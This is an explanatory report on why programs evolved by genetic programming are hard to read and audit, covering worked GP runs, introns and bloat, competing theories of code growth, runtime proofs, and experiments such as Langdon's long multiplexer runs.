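# Why programs produced by genetic programming are hard to understand and audit

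## How genetic programming writes programs, and what an audit must establish

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that keeps a population of computer programs, runs each on test inputs, and makes new programs from the better-scoring ones by recombination and random change. The user states what the program should achieve and supplies the building blocks, but does not write the program or fix its form in advance. Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea to R. M. Friedberg, who in 1958 had a computer make random changes to programs of 64 instructions. John Koza first ran GP in October 1987 and gave the field its name and standard form in a 1992 book. People have since used GP to fit equations to data, control industrial processes and design electrical circuits.

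An audit is an examination before deployment that aims to establish what a program will and will not do. Anyone auditing an evolved program can read all of its code, but much of it may be hard to understand, and there is no designer to ask what a given line is for.

### One run, by hand

Most GP systems store a program as a tree, with operations at the inner nodes and inputs or constants at the leaves. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) works through a run small enough to check on paper. The goal is an expression that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The building blocks are x, random constants between −5 and 5, and four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and "protected" division, written `%`. Protected division returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so that no program can crash.

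To score a program, the system runs it at 21 values of x (−1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0) and adds up the absolute errors. Those 21 inputs are the fitness cases. Zero is a perfect score. The population in this example is four, where a normal run would have at least 500, and it starts from four random trees:

| Random tree | What it computes | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| `(x + 1) - 0` | x + 1 | 7.7 |
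| `1 + (x * x)` | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| `2 + 0` | 2 | 17.98 |
| `x * (-1 - (-2))` | x | 28.7 |

Three of the four already contain code that does nothing (subtracting zero, adding zero, multiplying by one), and selection has not even begun.

Next the system picks parents at random. Programs with better scores have better odds, but a poor one can still be chosen. The system copies the best tree unchanged into the next generation. It mutates the third tree by replacing a randomly chosen part, the constant 2, with a random subtree. The new subtree is `x % x`, so the program now computes 1 everywhere and its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. The other two offspring come from crossover, which replaces a part of one parent with a part of another. One crossover yields a tree that computes x. The other replaces the first x of the product in `1 + (x * x)` with `x + 1` from the best tree. This gives `1 +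 ((x + 1) * x)`, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. The run stops because this program's error is zero.

The crossover point in the best tree fell on the plus sign, so the useless `- 0` was left out. Had it fallen one node higher, the winner would have been `1 + (((x + 1) - 0) * x)`, with the same perfect score. The scoring does not reward the shorter version. Poli and his co-authors call the example contrived. A real run usually takes ten to fifty generations, makes about 90% of its offspring by crossover, and is not guaranteed to find an exact answer.

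### Programs that are not trees

In linear GP, a program is a list of instructions that read from and write to registers, the machine's numbered storage slots. The winning expression would be written `R1 = x + 1; R1 = R1 * x; R0 = R1 + 1`, leaving the answer in R0. Cartesian GP encodes a graph as a string of integers in groups of three or four. One integer in each group specifies a node's operation and the others specify where its inputs come from, so later nodes may use a node's output several times or never. In a stack-based program, each instruction takes its arguments off a stack and puts its result back, as in `x 1 + x * 1 +`. Push, the language of Lee Spector's PushGP system, has a separate stack for each type of data and one more for code. A Push program can therefore manipulate pieces of itself as it runs, so an auditor cannot assume that the code that runs is the code as written.

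In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model writes the changes to programs, replacing the random operators. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) dates this approach from the systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) call each such edit "deliberate and semantically meaningful", but also describe the current systems as "fully automated black boxes".

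### Surplus code and tangled code

The surplus code was first noticed in the programs Koza presented in his 1992 book. Angeline (1994), in *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence*, observed that many of them contained segments that a person could delete without changing the result. Angeline called these segments introns, after the stretches of a gene that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein. In a note on that chapter, Angeline adds that others in the field called the effect "bloating" because they thought the extra code was bad. Angeline thought introns occurred only occasionally, but according to Banzhaf and colleagues, studies from 1995 and 1996 suggest that they make up 40% to 60% of all code in the early and middle parts of a run, and almost all of it later on. Researchers went on to argue at length about why evolution produces so much of it.

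The vocabulary has drifted over the years. These are the senses that matter for an audit:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bloat | Growth in size without a matching gain in score | `(x + 1) * x` becomes `((x + 1) - 0) * (x * 1)` |
| Structural intron | Code that the program never uses or never runs | `R5 = x * x`, where no later instruction reads R5 |
| Semantic intron | Code that runs but changes nothing | `a = a + 0` |
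| Redundant code | Code that repeats work done elsewhere in the program | `max(x * y, 3 + x * y)` |
| Effective code | The part that does affect the output | `x + 1` inside `(x + 1) - 0` |
| Entangled code | Effective code whose parts nobody can understand or change separately | `INDEX := M1` in an evolved search program |

Poli and colleagues use "bloat" only for program growth that brings no significant improvement in fitness. Some growth can be necessary, because random starting programs are often too small to solve anything.

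Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, borrow two more words from biology. The genotype is the whole evolved program, which crossover and mutation act on, and the phenotype is the effective code. They add that the surplus code is mainly structural in linear and Cartesian programs but mostly semantic in trees. An auditor can find a structural intron in a linear program mechanically, by tracing which registers feed the output, whereas a semantic intron is part of the computation and looks like working code until someone proves that it cancels out.

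Entangled code needs a longer look, because deleting introns does not touch it. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, evolved programs that find a key in a sorted array. One of them, after the researchers had cut it by hand from 50 nodes to 14, was a form of binary search, the textbook method that halves the range at every step. `M0` and `M1` mark the ends of the range, and the loop repeats three steps a fixed number of times before it returns `INDEX`:

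1. Set `INDEX` to the midpoint of the range.
2. If the key is larger than the element at that position, raise `M0` to the midpoint and then run `INDEX = M1`.
3. Otherwise, lower `M1` to the midpoint.

The assignment `INDEX = M1` supplies the correct answer if the key lies above the midpoint on the last pass. It looks like a mistake because it sends the search to the far end of the range, and on every earlier pass the first step of the next pass immediately overwrites it. Its purpose therefore depends on that first step, on how `M0` moves and on how many times the loop runs, which is set outside the evolved code. Removing the assignment would leave a program that still looks like binary search but returns wrong positions.

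### Reading, explaining and bounding

Writers on interpretability tend to run together three goals that an auditor has to keep apart.

Reading a program means following its code well enough to say what it does in general. Researchers usually use the number of nodes as a proxy for how hard this is. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (2025), which evolves rules for scheduling appointments, gives the usual reason that a person needs less effort to simulate a rule with fewer nodes. This is plausible, but the reader must also know exactly what the operators do. For example, `5 % (x - 2)` returns 5,000 at x = 2.001 but 1 at x = 2, because `%` is protected against division by zero. A reader who assumes `%` is ordinary division will miss this jump, even in a short program.

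Explaining an output means accounting for what the program did on a particular input. Some tools do this for models that nobody can read. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, as methods of "local explanation", which account for one prediction or a set of predictions by a trained model. An evolved expression's output is easier to explain because one can write down every intermediate value. At x = 0.5, the winning tree adds 1 to get 1.5, multiplies by 0.5 to get 0.75, and adds 1 to get 1.75. This trace is exact and complete, but it covers only one value of x.

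Bounding a program's behaviour means establishing a proved or statistical limit on its outputs or failures over a stated set of inputs. For example, the winning tree's output lies between 0.75 and 3 for every x from −1 to 1. A proof tool may establish a bound on a program that no person can follow. Someone who does understand a program may still overlook an input on which it fails. An audit must therefore deliver a bound, and reading and explaining the program are useful to the extent that they help establish it.

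The fitness score from evolution measures what a program did on the fitness cases and gives no direct evidence of what it does on other inputs. Suppose the worked example's building blocks had included `max` and the run had ended with `1 + ((x + 1) * max(x, -1))`. The `max` changes nothing on any of the 21 fitness cases, so the error is zero. But at x = −3 the program returns 3, where the target is 7. Banzhaf and colleagues call such code a "local" intron, meaning that it has no effect on the current fitness cases but may have one on other valid inputs. A "global" intron has no effect on any valid input. The distinction matters to an auditor but gets little attention. Deleting a local intron as junk can change the program's output on other inputs, while keeping it leaves in code that the fitness cases never tested.

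More testing helps, up to a point. Wolfson and colleagues evolved their fast search programs on arrays of 2 to 100 elements, then tried the best program of each run on random arrays of every length up to 5,000. In 35 of the 50 runs, it made no errors. The best programs from seven other runs scored 99.96%, and each failed systematically on a single key, usually the first or last in the array. The researchers also examined solutions by hand, and they quote Kenneth Kinnear's remark that, for algorithms with an infinite range of possible inputs, "no amount of testing can ever establish generality". Poli and colleagues, who are enthusiasts for GP, similarly warn practitioners that it "knows nothing about things it has not seen". Tests on fresh inputs can still support a statistical bound on the error rate, provided that they resemble the inputs the program will meet in use.

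### Transparent, or spaghetti

Many GP researchers hold that evolved programs are inherently transparent because they consist of symbols a person can read. *Kozax* (2025), which presents a GP software library, states that GP "automatically generates interpretable computer programs". Banzhaf and Bakurov contrast GP with "black-box" models such as deep neural networks and say that GP gives users "a completely different experience in terms of transparency". Poli and his co-authors say an obvious advantage of GP is that "we create visible programs". They also see an advantage in the results often being simple equations, but they advise practitioners to make sure that customers can understand them, for instance by simplifying them first.

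Other researchers in the field, by contrast, describe these programs as hard to understand. Wolfson's group writes that GP is "famous (some might say infamous) for producing spaghetti code", which is "arduous to analyze and comprehend". *EvoSpeak* (2025) grants that evolved trees are interpretable in principle but reports that in practice they often grow into large, deeply nested structures whose logic people struggle to follow. In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) call GP a "key enabler" of interpretable models, but point out that several algorithms on SRBench, a standard benchmark for evolving equations, produce models of more than 100 components on average, which they consider already too large to interpret. They base this judgement on their own experience, part of it in clinical work, and ask the field to test its claims on actual users.

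The optimists and pessimists differ partly because the optimists are mostly describing the notation, while the pessimists are describing the programs that evolution produces. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) acknowledges both, calling symbolic models "at least potentially, intrinsically interpretable" and bloat one of the main obstacles. But there is also a real disagreement. Banzhaf and Bakurov concede that programs bloat, but argue that only the phenotype needs explaining and that everything else is "a distraction". Their argument holds if the effective code, once extracted, is small and its parts make sense one at a time. The evolved binary search was down to 14 nodes, and its discoverers still had to work out what `INDEX := M1` was doing there.

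## Theory: why evolved programs grow and stay tangled

In the early 1990s researchers began to notice how program size changes during a GP run. In their field guide, Poli and colleagues write that average size usually barely changes for some generations, then climbs fast, typically with no matching rise in score. They write that the cause was "effectively a mystery for over a decade". The four surviving explanations differ on what purpose, if any, the extra code serves, which matters to an auditor who has to read it.

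### Growth has to come from selection

Crossover is the obvious suspect, since it pastes pieces of one program into another. But standard crossover chooses the branch it removes and the branch it inserts by the same rule, so on average it takes out as many nodes as it puts in. Poli and McPhee turned this observation into an exact "size evolution equation", which Poli and colleagues give in simplified form:

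expected change in mean size = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ) − Φ(ℓ))

Here Φ(ℓ) is the share of the current population with size ℓ, p(ℓ) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size, and the sum runs over all program sizes. The equation holds when new programs come only from selection and from crossover that treats both parents alike. Under those conditions, mean size can rise only if selection picks larger programs more often than their share of the population.

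Suppose a population has two programs, one with 5 nodes and a score of 2, the other with 15 nodes and a score of 3. Their mean size is 10 nodes. If the probability of selection is proportional to score, the short program has a 40% chance of becoming a parent and the long one 60%, so the expected mean size in the next generation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 nodes.

Price's theorem, a result from population genetics, gives the same answer. It equates the change in a trait's mean with the covariance between the trait and fitness (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by mean fitness. In the example, the mean of size times score is (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5, and the product of the two means is 10 × 2.5 = 25. The covariance is therefore 2.5, and dividing it by the mean score of 2.5 gives a growth of one node. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the sizes, which is 25, gives the size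 penalty that would stop this growth, 0.1 points per node. With that penalty both programs score 1.5, so neither has an advantage.

None of this explains bloat, because it leaves open why longer programs should score better on average when their extra code does no useful work.

### More long programs than short ones

In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) used mutation to evolve controllers for a simulated ant that has to follow a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and used Price's theorem to trace the programs' growth to selection. They argued that after a while the search hardly ever finds a better program, so most of the new programs that survive only equal the score of existing ones. Any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones, so a search that does not select for length will find the long ones more often.

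Large programs far outnumber small ones. If every operation takes two arguments, the number of different tree shapes with n internal nodes is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, divided by 2n + 1. For n = 3 this is 35 / 7 = 5 shapes. For n = 10 it is 352,716 / 21 = 16,796. If each shape can be filled in with four operations and two kinds of leaf, there are 5,120 programs with 3 internal nodes and about 36 trillion with 10.

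Those totals matter because, for many kinds of program, the share with the desired behaviour does not shrink as fast as the number of programs grows. According to Poli and colleagues, the proportion of programs that compute any particular function is nearly constant above some threshold size, and this has been proved for expression trees without side effects and for machine code without loops. If one program in a thousand computed the target at both sizes, there would be about 5 short versions and 36 billion long ones. (This is only an illustration, since three internal nodes may well be below the threshold.) When programs can contain loops, many random ones never finish. In one simple machine language with loops, the probability that a program of length L halts falls roughly as 1/√L. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so long programs that halt still far outnumber short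 ones.

The argument assumes a fixed scoring function, operators that do not favour short programs, and a search that meets equal-scoring programs roughly in proportion to how many exist. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because mutation and crossover only reach programs close to the ones they start from. For linear GP, *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) makes a related argument using editing distance, the number of edits that separate a program from a correct one. A program sampled from those one instruction longer can be expected to reduce that distance by more. In the paper's experiments, programs kept growing even though the operators added and removed instructions with equal probability.

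On this account, surplus code has no function. Evolved programs are long because nearly all possible programs are long, much as a shuffled deck is out of order because nearly all arrangements of the cards are.

### Padding as protection

The protection theory gives surplus code a job. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, start from the damage that crossover does. In an early generation of one of their runs, the most common result of a crossover was a much worse score, and the second most common was no change. A crossover that lands in an intron usually does no harm, so a program that consists mostly of introns is a smaller target. Their measure of this is "effective fitness", which simplifies to:

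effective fitness = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e / C_a)

The program's score is f, and p_c is the probability that it undergoes crossover. C_e is the size of its effective code and C_a is its total size, so C_e / C_a is the probability that the crossover falls in effective code. The probability that a crossover there makes the program worse is p_d.

With f = 1, p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, a program of 10 nodes, all effective, has an effective fitness of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. A program of 100 nodes that contains the same 10 effective nodes has an effective fitness of 1 − 0.072 = 0.928. Both programs compute the same thing and have the same score, but the padded one is expected to leave 3.3 times as many working copies in the next generation.

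Nordin and Banzhaf assume that selection is proportional to score, that crossover exchanges blocks of code, and that crossover inside some introns never harms the program. They leave out copies of a program that crossover recreates by chance. Their formula describes only how introns spread once they exist. How quickly a system can produce introns depends on its building blocks and size limits.

Shortening the effective code raises effective fitness, as adding introns does, so Nordin and Banzhaf also argue that evolution has a built-in pressure towards "short, elegant and general solutions", hidden among the introns. That would be good news for auditors. The pressure can even favour a program with a lower score. With the same probabilities, a program that scores 1 and has 20 effective nodes out of 40 has an effective fitness of 0.64. If it loses ten effective nodes and its score drops to 0.9,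 its effective fitness rises to 0.684, so the worse program spreads.

By the same arithmetic, this pressure fades as introns accumulate. If each of these two programs gains another 960 introns, their effective fitnesses become 0.986 and 0.893. The program with the better score now has the higher effective fitness, and being shorter brings almost no advantage. Late in a run, when introns can make up nearly all of the code, the mechanism probably does little to keep the effective part short.

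Nordin and Banzhaf also work out when evolved code should become modular. If a system offers subroutines, a program can store a repeated block once and call it where needed. Suppose a block of 12 nodes occurs three times. Storing it once removes 24 nodes, while three calls of 2 nodes each and a definition of 3 nodes add 9. The effective code shrinks by 15 nodes, so crossover is less likely to disrupt it. Short or rarely repeated blocks don't shrink the code this way, which is how they explain why subroutines do not appear on simple problems. They had only initial experiments to support this.

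*Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still calls protection "one prominent theory" and extends it to damage from mutation. Cartesian programs have a fixed length, which caps their size whatever the cause of growth.

### Harmless cuts are small cuts

In a 1998 doctoral thesis, Soule tested the protection theory on three problems from very different fields. Soule found that protection definitely causes growth but is too weak to account for all of it, and attributed the rest to "removal bias", which depends on where introns sit in a tree.

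Inactive code tends to lie low in the tree, in branches that are smaller than average. When crossover removes one of these branches, the program keeps its score. But the branch that goes in is of ordinary size, because crossover draws it from anywhere in the other parent. This gives:

growth of an unharmed child = mean size of inserted branches − mean size of branches removed without harm

Suppose half of all crossovers remove inactive branches averaging 3 nodes, and the other half remove active branches averaging 11. The average removed branch then has 7 nodes, and suppose the average inserted branch does too. Children that lost an inactive branch grow by 4 nodes on average and keep their parent's score. Children that lost an active branch shrink by 4 nodes on average and usually score worse. The mean size stays the same, as the size evolution equation requires. If selection then discards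 all the children that lost an active branch, the mean rises by 4 nodes.

The explanation applies only to programs that are trees, because it depends on small branches at the bottom, and only if they already contain some inactive code. Growth then sustains itself, because the larger branch lands where its value does not matter and becomes inactive code too. Soule also found that sparser trees grow faster.

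### Too many tiny programs

The most recent of the four explanations makes no use of introns. Crossover leaves the mean size alone, but it does change how sizes spread around the mean. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, asked what sizes a population would settle into under crossover alone, with no selection. Their answer is a "Lagrange distribution of the second kind". For programs in which every operation takes a arguments, the probability of a tree with n internal nodes is:

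Pr(n) = (1 − a·p) × C(an + 1, n) × (1 − p)^((a − 1)n + 1) × p^n

C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m, and p is a constant that depends on a and on the mean size. With two-argument operations a tree has 2n + 1 nodes in all, and the formula becomes:

Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)^(n + 1) × p^n

where p = (2μ + 1 − √(4μ + 5)) / (4μ + 4) and μ is the mean number of nodes.

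For a mean of 29 nodes, p is (59 − 11) / 120 = 0.4. Single-node programs make up 0.2 × 1 × 0.6 = 12% of the population, three-node programs 8.6%, and five-node programs 6.9%. So more than a quarter of the programs have five nodes or fewer, and a small share of very large programs brings the average up to 29.

Programs with five nodes or fewer can hardly ever solve a practical problem. If selection discards all of them, the mean size of the rest is 39 nodes. If crossover then spreads the sizes out again around this new mean, about 23% of the population once more has five nodes or fewer, and discarding those raises the mean to 50. Growth is slower in a real run, because selection is less strict and crossover does not have time to restore the full distribution between rounds of selection. But the cycle has no natural end, because crossover keeps producing tiny programs and selection keeps removing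 them.

The distribution is a well-supported conjecture. The paper argues that repeated crossover breaks up any link between different parts of a tree, so that all shapes of a given size become equally likely. It then proposes a formula chosen to preserve the mean and to agree with a result already proved for one-argument functions. A full proof was "beyond our mathematical capabilities", so the paper tests the formula with simulations instead. Populations of 100,000 trees, run for 500 generations with operations of one to five arguments, matched it closely. In the example given, applying the equation for a further round of crossover also left the formula almost unchanged, with errors of less than 0.05%. The formula assumes that all operations in a system take the same number of arguments and that crossover points are equally likely everywhere.

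The original theory assumed that the population is large enough to contain every relevant size, and it did not explain what makes short programs unfit. A later refinement addresses both gaps. It predicts that smaller populations should bloat more slowly than larger ones, and that bloat should appear only on problems where short programs do worse than long ones. Related work found that a cap on program size increases the excess of tiny programs and, in experiments, sped up growth for the first 10 or 15 generations.

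### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | Why selection ends up with longer programs | Needs crossover? | Needs introns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness causes bloat | Most programs with a given score are long | No | No |
| Protection | Padding absorbs damaging changes | No, but needs damaging changes of some kind | Yes |
| Removal bias | Harmless cuts remove small branches | Yes, or a similar exchange of branches | Yes |
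| Crossover bias | Crossover makes many tiny programs, which fail | Yes | No |

All four mechanisms act through the covariance in Price's theorem, because each is a reason for program size and fitness to rise together. Several can therefore operate in the same run, and their effects can add up. For instance, crossover bias could drive growth while programs are still small, and protection could drive it once introns have built up.

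Researchers disagree mainly about which cause is primary. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protection theory and found it incomplete. They attribute bloat mainly to the shape of the search space and consider it, in the absence of bias, "in general inherent in any search technique using a variable length representation". If so, changing the crossover operator can slow the growth but not remove its source. Further experiments by Soule and Heckendorn, in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, instead favoured protection and removal bias and seemed to refute the "drift" hypothesis. The theories also differ in whether they can explain growth without crossover, since crossover bias cannot account for bloat in a system that only mutates programs, the kind Langdon and Poli studied.

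A simulation from 2002 suggests that at least two of the causes can coexist. As Poli and colleagues describe it, the model has no program structure and represents each individual as three numbers: its fitness, its amount of active code and its amount of inactive code. Mutation changes the two amounts without favouring growth or shrinkage. The predictions of "fitness causes bloat" and of the protection theory both came true in this model, which makes it hard to infer a cause from growth alone. However, the model is so simple that parts of it may have no counterpart in real GP. Poli and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the field still lacked a single accepted theory.

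### What mathematicians have proved about growth

Runtime analysis uses proofs to determine how many steps a simple search needs, on average, to solve a given problem. In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) study the (1+1) GP. This search keeps one tree, changes it through random insertions, deletions and substitutions, and accepts the new tree unless it scores worse.

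One of their test problems is MAJORITY. The leaves of a tree are variables and their negations, and the tree scores a point for each variable that appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. A tree with the leaves not-x1, x1, x2, x3, not-x3, not-x3 scores 2, for x1 and x2. The tree is never executed, so the problem models variable-length search but hardly models programming. Trees can still bloat, because extra copies of a variable that already earns a point don't lower the score.

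If the search breaks ties in favour of the smaller tree, it needs on the order of T + n log n steps, where n is the number of variables and T is the size of the starting tree. Doerr and colleagues prove that without this preference it needs at most on the order of T log T + n (log n)³ steps. For 1,000 variables, ignoring the starting tree and constant factors, this is about 6,900 steps against at most 330,000. They also prove that the tree is unlikely to outgrow the best solution by more than a factor made up of powers of log n, whereas earlier analyses of this problem had to assume a limit on bloat. They still recommend controlling tree size if one wants small solutions.

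Lissovoi and Oliveto (2018), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, note that nobody has proved that the preference for small trees makes MAJORITY faster, because the larger figure is only an upper limit. They also list as an open problem how to bound tree size without size control on ORDER, a related problem in which a variable scores only if it appears before its negation. Insertions there are slightly favoured over deletions, and larger trees offer more places for harmless insertions, so trees tend to keep growing.

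Controlling size can also keep a search from solving a problem. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) introduces three variants of MAJORITY. In one of them, a variable scores only if it has at least c more positive copies than negative ones. If c is 2 and a tree has no copies of x1, adding one copy makes the tree larger without raising its score, so a search that favors smaller trees always rejects it and never reaches a second. In experiments, the same search without a size preference solved the problem.

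Another variant requires a two-thirds majority and gives slightly more points for larger ones. A variable with no negative copies scores 1.5 points with one positive copy, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three. The search solves this variant with size control but fails without it, because it keeps adding copies of variables that already score, and as the tree grows, some of the others almost certainly never reach their majority. The third variant keeps the two-thirds rule but drops the bonus. The search seems to solve it without size control, though experiments show that it is much slower. Kötzing and colleagues prove that a search that joins two whole trees and then prunes the result can solve all three variants, so combining programs can make up for what is lost by preferring smaller ones.

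Later results deal with trees that compute something. *Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (2019) proves that, with a limit on tree size, the usual mutation operator can get stuck permanently, which makes the expected running time infinite. In experiments with such a limit, *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) finds that the search would reach a solution sooner without it, but that the limit leaves fewer unwanted operators in the final program. These proofs mostly concern a single program changed by mutation, without a population or standard crossover. They show that a size preference can determine whether a search succeeds at all, but they don't establish how large a program from an ordinary GP run will be.

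### Growth without any introns

Geometric semantic GP shows that programs can explode in size even if every part contributes to the output. Ordinary crossover cuts and pastes code without regard to what it does. The geometric version is designed to produce a child whose outputs lie between those of its parents, and it does this by taking a weighted average:

child = k × parent 1 + (1 − k) × parent 2

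where k is a random number between 0 and 1. On a fitness case where the parents return 4 and 10, a child with k = 0.5 returns 7. The method often beats standard GP at fitting equations to data. But each child contains both parents whole.

*Solving the Exponential Growth of Symbolic Regression Trees* (Martins, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) gives the expected program size after g generations of this crossover as 2^g × S + (2^g − 1) × b, where S is the average size at the start and b is the number of nodes needed to join two parents. Programs that start with an average of 10 nodes reach an expected 2^20 × 10 = 10,485,760 nodes after 20 generations, not counting the nodes added to join parents. This growth does not depend on selection. The size evolution equation does not apply because the operator only adds code.

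The giant expression has no introns either, because both parents influence the child's output unless k is exactly 0 or 1. But it does contain repetition. In one run that Martins and colleagues examined, only 17 of the 1,000 starting trees survived into the later generations, and each appeared many times within the same program. An algebraic rewrite can therefore collect the copies and add up their weights.

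Implementations save memory by storing each parent once and pointing to it. *The Effect of Multi-Generational Selection in Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2022) explains that this replaces exponential growth with polynomial growth. It helps an auditor less, because the final expression still has all ten million nodes when written out without simplification.

### Size is not readability

Program growth directly affects what an audit can conclude about behaviour on new inputs. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse an evolved equation may do on new data than on its fitness cases. One term in that limit is the logarithm of the number of tree structures the search may consider. For the trees counted earlier, the logarithm rises from about 8.5 with 3 internal nodes to about 31 with 10. Letting programs grow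 therefore weakens the guarantee, although this does not mean that a particular program will fail.

These theories explain little about whether anyone can follow a program, because their variables are total size, effective size and score. Every formula above gives the same result for two programs with the same values, even if one consists of separate steps and the other is tangled.

The closest measure of tangling in the formula for effective fitness is p_d, the probability that a change to effective code does damage. When many parts depend on one another, changing one is more likely to break the rest, so tangled code should have a higher p_d. Nordin and Banzhaf do not use p_d this way, but suppose two programs have the same score and 14 effective nodes each, with p_d = 0.6 for the tidy one, p_d = 0.9 for the tangled one, and p_c = 0.9 again for both. Without introns, their effective fitnesses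 are 0.46 and 0.19, so selection strongly favours the tidy program. If introns bring each program to 500 nodes, the values are 0.985 and 0.977, and the tidy program's advantage almost disappears. If this reading is right, introns protect tangled code from the only selection pressure that might have made it tidier.

Representing programs as trees may add another obstacle. Soule and Heckendorn report that the nodes near the root become effectively fixed in the very early generations. Later generations must then build around those nodes, even if the nodes don't suit the code added later.

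Theories of bloat explain in several ways the 36 nodes that Wolfson's group could delete from the evolved binary search, but they don't explain `INDEX := M1`, which the group had to keep.

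## Controlled experiments: what the extra code is and does

Researchers can find out what an instruction does by switching it off, running the program again and comparing the outputs. They have done this with evolved programs since the 1990s. They have also altered the search to see whether programs still grow, and injected errors into finished programs to see how far the errors spread.

### Switching instructions off

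Nordin and Banzhaf counted introns to test their protection theory. They evolved a population of 2,000 linear programs to reproduce a polynomial with large constants on ten fitness cases. They then replaced each instruction in a program, one at a time, with one that does nothing. If the output stayed the same on all ten cases, they counted the original instruction as an intron.

From generation 2 to 7, scores improved quickly and program length changed little. Effective length then fell. After that, total length began to grow exponentially, while effective length stayed small and the average score kept improving. After generation 15, damaging crossovers became rarer and harmless ones more common, as the protection theory predicts. But any process that adds introns would have this effect, so the result is evidence that introns absorb crossovers, but only weak evidence that they spread because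 they do so.

Testing instructions one at a time misses pairs that cancel out, such as `a = a + 1` followed by `a = a - 1`. Nordin and Banzhaf found that introns their test could detect soon replaced these pairs. The test can also overcount introns. If a program runs `R1 = x * x` twice in a row, switching off either copy changes nothing, so both count as introns, yet deleting both would break the program.

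In another run they subtracted a fixed penalty for length from the score. The introns disappeared after some generations, but the search no longer reached the best solution.

### Changing the search

Smith and Harries found in 1998 that removing introns slows program growth but does not stop it. Protection and removal bias both depend on introns, so they cannot explain all of the growth.

In Soule and Heckendorn's 2002 experiments, programs grew more when the search also made single-node mutations. These mutations swap one node for another and leave a program the same size, so they did not add the extra code themselves. But they were another source of damage, and the protection theory predicts that programs will accumulate more padding in response.

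Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, removed crossover. Their system keeps weights on the grammar rules for building an expression. In each generation it builds 500 expressions from scratch, so none inherits code from a parent. It then raises the weights of the rules used in the two best expressions and lowers the weights of those used in the two worst. The task was to recover a materials science formula for how far a spring and a damper, mounted side by side, move under a constant force.

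Over 20 runs, the average expression in the new system stayed almost the same size, whereas in standard GP it shrank at first and then grew exponentially. The better of the new system's two versions found the exact formula in 5 of 20 runs, so a search can succeed without accumulating surplus code. The comparison doesn't isolate crossover as the cause of growth, because the grammar also ruled out expressions that mix units, such as seconds added to metres. In the standard GP runs, the best program ended up very small although most of the population was very large, so average size can be a poor guide to the size of the program an auditor receives.

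### A hundred thousand generations of one small problem

Most GP runs stop after a few dozen generations, but Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran GP for thousands. The task was the 6-input multiplexer, a circuit with two address bits and four data bits that outputs the data bit the address selects. Langdon used all 64 possible inputs as fitness cases, so a perfect score proves that a program is correct. Programs were built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and crossover was the only source of change.

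In the first run, with a population of 500, every program had a perfect score by generation 312. The trees kept growing until one reached the limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. Langdon then ran ten populations of 50 without a size limit, some of them for 100,000 generations. Their largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, although only two of the ten runs solved the problem. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) later extended runs on a polynomial-fitting task to a million generations, with programs of almost 400 million instructions.

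One tree from generation 400 of the multiplexer experiment had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 were effective. Nearly all of the extra nodes lay beneath what Langdon calls constants, subtrees that return the same value for every input. The extra code did not include spare copies of the solution, since for thousands of generations the average tree contained just one subtree with a perfect score, normally the whole tree.

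Even a very small expression can be constant. NAND of a bit with itself gives the opposite bit, so `D0 AND (D0 NAND D0)` is always 0. If that 0 feeds into another AND, the result is 0 whatever the other branch computes, so that branch can grow to any size.

Large subtrees also tend to become constant without such a neat contradiction, because each operation can lose information. Langdon measures the information in a subtree's output as its entropy over the 64 cases:

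S = −64 × (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p is the share of cases in which the output is 1, and q is the share in which it is 0. A single input is 1 in half of the cases, which gives the maximum of 64 bits. An AND of two different inputs is 1 in a quarter of the cases and carries 51.9 bits. An AND of four inputs carries 21.6 bits, and an AND of all six carries 7.4. Once the number of bits reaches zero, the subtree's output is constant, and nothing inside the subtree affects the rest of the program.

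During 500 generations after generation 312, about 498 of the 500 crossovers in each generation changed only code beneath one of these constants. On average, 1.9 of these 498 crossovers and 0.8 of the other two made the program worse. A crossover elsewhere in the tree was therefore about a hundred times as likely to make the program worse (40% against 0.4%).

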